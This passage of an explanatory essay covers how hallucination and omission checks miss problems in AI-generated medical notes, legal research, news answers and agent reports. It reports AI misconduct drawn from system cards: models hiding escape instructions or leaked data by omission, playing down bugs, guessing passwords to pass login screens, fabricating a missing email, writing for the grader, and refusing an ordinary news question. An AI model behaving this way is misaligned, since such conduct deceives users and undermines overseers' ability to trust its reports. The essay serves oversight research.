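*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Even the lowest is more than a thousand times the rate Pieces advertised. The advertised rate could still be right, because Pieces counted only severe hallucinations. But only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients, so a hospital would have found little to compare that rate with.

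Requiring the company to explain its metric lets a hospital see what the company chose to count. An audit may be less useful, because an auditor could confirm the rate of false statements without the hospital learning that nobody had counted omissions.

### Two scores for a clinical note

Some medical studies score missing information separately from incorrect information. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares model-written notes with physician-written notes on scales from 1 to 5. No note of either kind received a 1 on either of the two scales below.

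| | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, average | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Correctness, ratings of 2 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Completeness, average | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Completeness, ratings of 2 | 12 of 150 | 3 of 150 |

If a hospital had set the pass mark at 3 and checked only correctness, every note would have passed. With the same pass mark for completeness, 12 of the model's ratings and 3 of the physicians' would have fallen below it. But the model's average was further behind the physicians' on correctness than on completeness, so a hospital that checked only completeness would have underestimated the difference between the model and the physicians.

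Omissions can also be more common than hallucinations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measured both in advice on treating strokes. A single model hallucinated in 33.6% of cases on average and omitted something in 38.5%. A system of several cooperating agents reduced these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters advertised that its method avoids hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools from both companies and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4.

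They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed support from a source. This definition is broader than a promise about citations, because a citation can be free of hallucination in the sense that it leads to a real case, even if that case is irrelevant to the lawyer's point. A company and its critics could therefore agree about every answer and still publish very different hallucination rates.

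Three invented answers illustrate what a law firm would learn from different checks:

| Answer | Does the cited case exist? | Does the answer follow from it? | Is the answer right today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a correct rule but cites an invented case | No | No | Yes |
| States a correct rule but cites a real case about something else | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accurately reports a case that a court has since overruled | Yes | Yes | No |

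A firm can catch the invented case by looking up whether each case exists. It has to read the cases to catch the irrelevant one and check their later history to catch the overruled one. If it tests only whether the stated rule is correct, it will approve the first two answers, and a lawyer who copies either into a court filing could be in serious trouble.

The rates are from 2024 and the products have changed since, so they are poor evidence of how often today's tools fail. A buyer still needs to know whether a seller's promise covers the citations or the answers.

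### News assistants

Public broadcasters have examined AI assistants with broader criteria. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

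The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%. An overseer who measured only accuracy would therefore have missed more than half of the answers with significant problems. The other problems included sources that didn't support the answer, missing context, opinions presented as facts, and "editorialization", where the assistant adds a value judgement that is not in the source.

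The choice of criterion also changes which assistant looks best:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |

Copilot tied for the fewest sourcing problems but had by far the most trouble with context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers. A short answer makes fewer claims that need a source, and it leaves more out.

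In an answer about climate change, ChatGPT stated that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. Both numbers were in the source, but the researchers had recorded 219 events and had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. A reader would think that climate change had intensified 11% of the events investigated, when the share was 86%.

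Other answers differ less obviously from their sources but would still fail the intent standard. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence. Asked what NATO does, Copilot turned a politician's praise for the alliance in a Czech Radio interview into a plain statement of fact, much as output E does with Dr Lee's guess. ChatGPT described Donald Trump's way of calculating tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A strict check of each claim against its source could catch the last two errors, but it might miss the first because the jokes were in the programme, apart from some altered wording.

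Broader criteria leave more to the journalists' judgement. The share of answers with a significant context problem ranged from 4% to 24% across the participating organisations. EBU acknowledges that journalists may have applied the scales differently, but the questions were also in different languages and drew on different sources. Wide variation was not limited to context, since accuracy ratings ranged from 8% to 40%.

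Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier round of the study to 37% in the later one. All four assistants have had new models since then.

### Reading the report instead of the log

The journalists could open the sources, but people who oversee AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) often read only the agent's own report, because the full log of what it did may run to thousands of lines.

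Suppose two agents produce logs, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that D₂ also records a failed test. Both agents write the same report, O: "I added the login page and updated the documentation." Every claim in the report follows from both logs:

> D₁ ⊨ s and D₂ ⊨ s, for every claim s in O

Even a perfectly accurate checker will approve both reports if it checks one claim at a time, because neither report contains a claim about the test. To find the difference, it has to start from the log and check whether the report includes each important event, as in a coverage test.

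A claim-by-claim check can catch an omission if every report has to cover a fixed list of items. For example, if every report must include the line "Tests that failed:", the agent has to either mention the failure or write something false, which a checker can catch. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* uses a similar idea for patients with heart failure. The system answers a fixed list of questions about each patient, so a physician can see when an answer is missing. Such lists help only with problems that their designers thought of.

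Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported two relevant cases in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document that describes the model's tests. In both cases, another model, called an "auditor", invented situations to test unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.5.

In one case, Claude searched the web for news about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The auditor returned fake articles reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. Claude then told the user, who could not see the search results, about recent progress in the field as though the search had found it. Comparing the reply with the results would reveal the problem, because its claims aren't in them. But the reply might well pass a check against the real world, since the scandal was invented and Claude was drawing on what it already knew about the field.

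The other case would be harder to catch. Claude saw two versions of the same file because the auditor made a formatting error. One had harmless advice about using the computer, and the other had instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. Claude described only the harmless version to the user, but it did so accurately, so a claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic called both cases lying by omission but did not find them particularly concerning in themselves. It attributed them to training that teaches the model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or file. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during the first case, they found patterns associated with ignoring prompt injections and another they had labelled "holding back one's true thoughts".

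Anthropic has itself relied on summaries for oversight. To look for worrying behaviour during the training of Opus 4.5, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand sampled transcripts and then rate how concerning each summary was. This turned up a range of concerning behaviour in a sample too large for any team of people to read. But if a summary left out the one alarming step in a transcript, Sonnet 4.5 could not catch it when rating the summary.

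### How often do models leave out bad news?

Anthropic has since measured omissions and contradictions separately. For its system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic took transcripts of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as tests that did not pass, and asked models to summarise the work. Some requests were flattering: "Looks like you did a great job!" A model failed if it didn't mention the problems.

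Earlier Claude models failed more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) puts the failure rate at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. These rates don't describe ordinary work, because the test is deliberately hard and uses only transcripts in which the original model misled the user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a very different measure. An automatic classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, and flagged only clear-cut cases. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

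Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 65.2% in one evaluation and 0.46% in the other. The choice of transcripts must explain some of the gap, since one evaluation used only difficult cases and the other covered training much more widely. The definitions also differ. A report that leaves out a failed test doesn't contradict the log, so the 0.46% alone doesn't show how often the model left out failures.

Even a direct instruction to report a problem doesn't always work. In another test, Anthropic gave models access to its internal systems and arranged for the answers to leak, for example through a file that should have been restricted. It distinguished between models that mentioned the leaked information in their answers and models that also disclosed that they shouldn't have had it. Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about 25% of the episodes where it had seen one, even when the system prompt asked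 it to report any leak. When the prompt described using leaked information as cheating, all the Claude models became less likely to mention that they had used it.

A follow-up question worked much better, with the models admitting in the vast majority of cases that they had seen leaked information when asked specifically about it. Unlike Bronston's answer about the company's account, an agent's report may contain no clue that something is missing, so the overseer should ask about leaks, failures and skipped steps every time.

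A report can mention a problem and still play it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, 2 of 42 records had no age, and the existing code counted those ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and explained what it had done. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called this a "convention", warned that they lowered the average and offered to change it. Both reports were accurate and mentioned the missing ages, so both would pass entailment and coverage checks. Only the intent standard covers whether a busy reader would realise that the code was wrong. Reasonable people could disagree about Mythos 5's wording, since it did include the warning.

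### What training rewards

Developers train models partly by scoring their outputs, so the definition behind the score affects what the models learn to write. Take a summary with five claims. The model has a 95% chance of getting each of the first three right, a 90% chance for the fourth and a 60% chance for the fifth, perhaps because the source is unclear on that point. Under the all-or-nothing rule, with independent errors, the chance of a reward is:

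> 0.95³ × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 46%

If the model leaves out the fifth claim, the chance rises to 77%. Making the claim vaguer would also raise it. Rashkin and colleagues' comparison of copied summaries with journalists' highlights suggests that copying is safer still. If the unclear point was the one the reader most needed, the training has made the summary worse while raising its score.

The Opus 4.5 cases offer some evidence that training can accidentally teach a model to leave things out. Anthropic looked for the same internal patterns in a random sample of training transcripts and found a number in which the model recognised a prompt injection and ignored it without telling the user. In one, the injected text told it to write in capital letters. The developers wanted the model to ignore such instructions, but training may also have taught it not to mention them.

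A developer could instead reward outputs that seem to give the reader what the author intended, or what the user needs. That reduces the incentive to omit, but it can reward guessing. Suppose the doctor's letter doesn't make clear when Mr Ortiz can go home, and the grader gives a point for a discharge date that turns out to be right. If a guess has probability *p* of being right and a wrong guess costs *c* points, while saying nothing earns zero, then guessing pays whenever:

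> p > c ÷ (1 + c)

Any guess is worth making if wrong guesses carry no penalty, but if each one loses 2 points, the model should guess only when it is more than two-thirds sure. A grader who can't tell a lucky guess from a supported claim will reward both, and one who checks only whether the date is plausible will also reward most wrong guesses.

The clearest measurements of this problem come from computer use, where models work with a screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic found that a small fraction of the training tasks for Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. Some models in training then guessed common ones such as "admin123", and the scoring favoured attempts that got past the screen. In a separate test with the same problem, every Claude model guessed at credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more extreme in about 20% of its attempts.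 About half of the computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed shortcuts, and Anthropic temporarily removed those environments.

Another of its tests asks the model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The right response is to report that it's missing, but a model may write the email itself and send it. A grader who checks only that the recipient got a suitable email would give this full marks. A model faces the same choice between reporting a gap and inventing something to fill it when a summary seems to need a fact that the source lacks.

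Models may also write with the grader in mind. At the start of this stage of training, Mythos 5.1's reasoning mentioned a grader in most of the longer agentic coding episodes. In the alignment and honesty training tasks, the rate was around 5% at the end. A model that reasons about how it will be scored can more easily learn that nobody checks for omissions, though mentioning a grader isn't evidence of cheating.

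A score can combine both tests by rewarding each of the source's main claims that the summary covers and penalizing each unsupported claim it adds. The developer must then decide how many omitted claims are as bad as one unsupported claim.

### What stricter checks cost

Stricter checks raise more false alarms. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 notes have a serious omission. If the better of Fox and colleagues' two omission-finding methods performed as it did in their test, it would flag about 18 of those notes and miss the other 32. It would also flag about 59 complete notes. Staff would find nothing wrong with about three out of every four flagged notes, and would probably start to skim.

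Review also takes time. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the links often led to pages that didn't support it. Better links can shorten this work. In a pilot of the heart-failure system, which links key details to the original records, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without becoming less accurate. But links only help reviewers check statements that were included, so links alone won't help them notice an omission.

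Strictness can also make a system less useful. Copilot refused to explain the Frosta case, one of Norway's biggest recent news stories, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. The refusal contained no false or unsupported claims, and the study left refusals out of its ratings. Refusals were rare, at 17 of 3,113 questions, but a company under pressure to lower its error rate could easily make its system refuse more often.

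A strict rule against omission makes outputs longer. Anthropic notes that it may often be desirable for a model not to mention a prompt injection. Someone who asks for a summary of 40 web pages probably doesn't want a paragraph about each piece of hidden text. But the person responsible for the computer in the Opus 4.5 test would certainly want to know about a file with instructions for escaping containment. An agent could give the user a short summary and list everything suspicious separately, as long as somebody reads the list.
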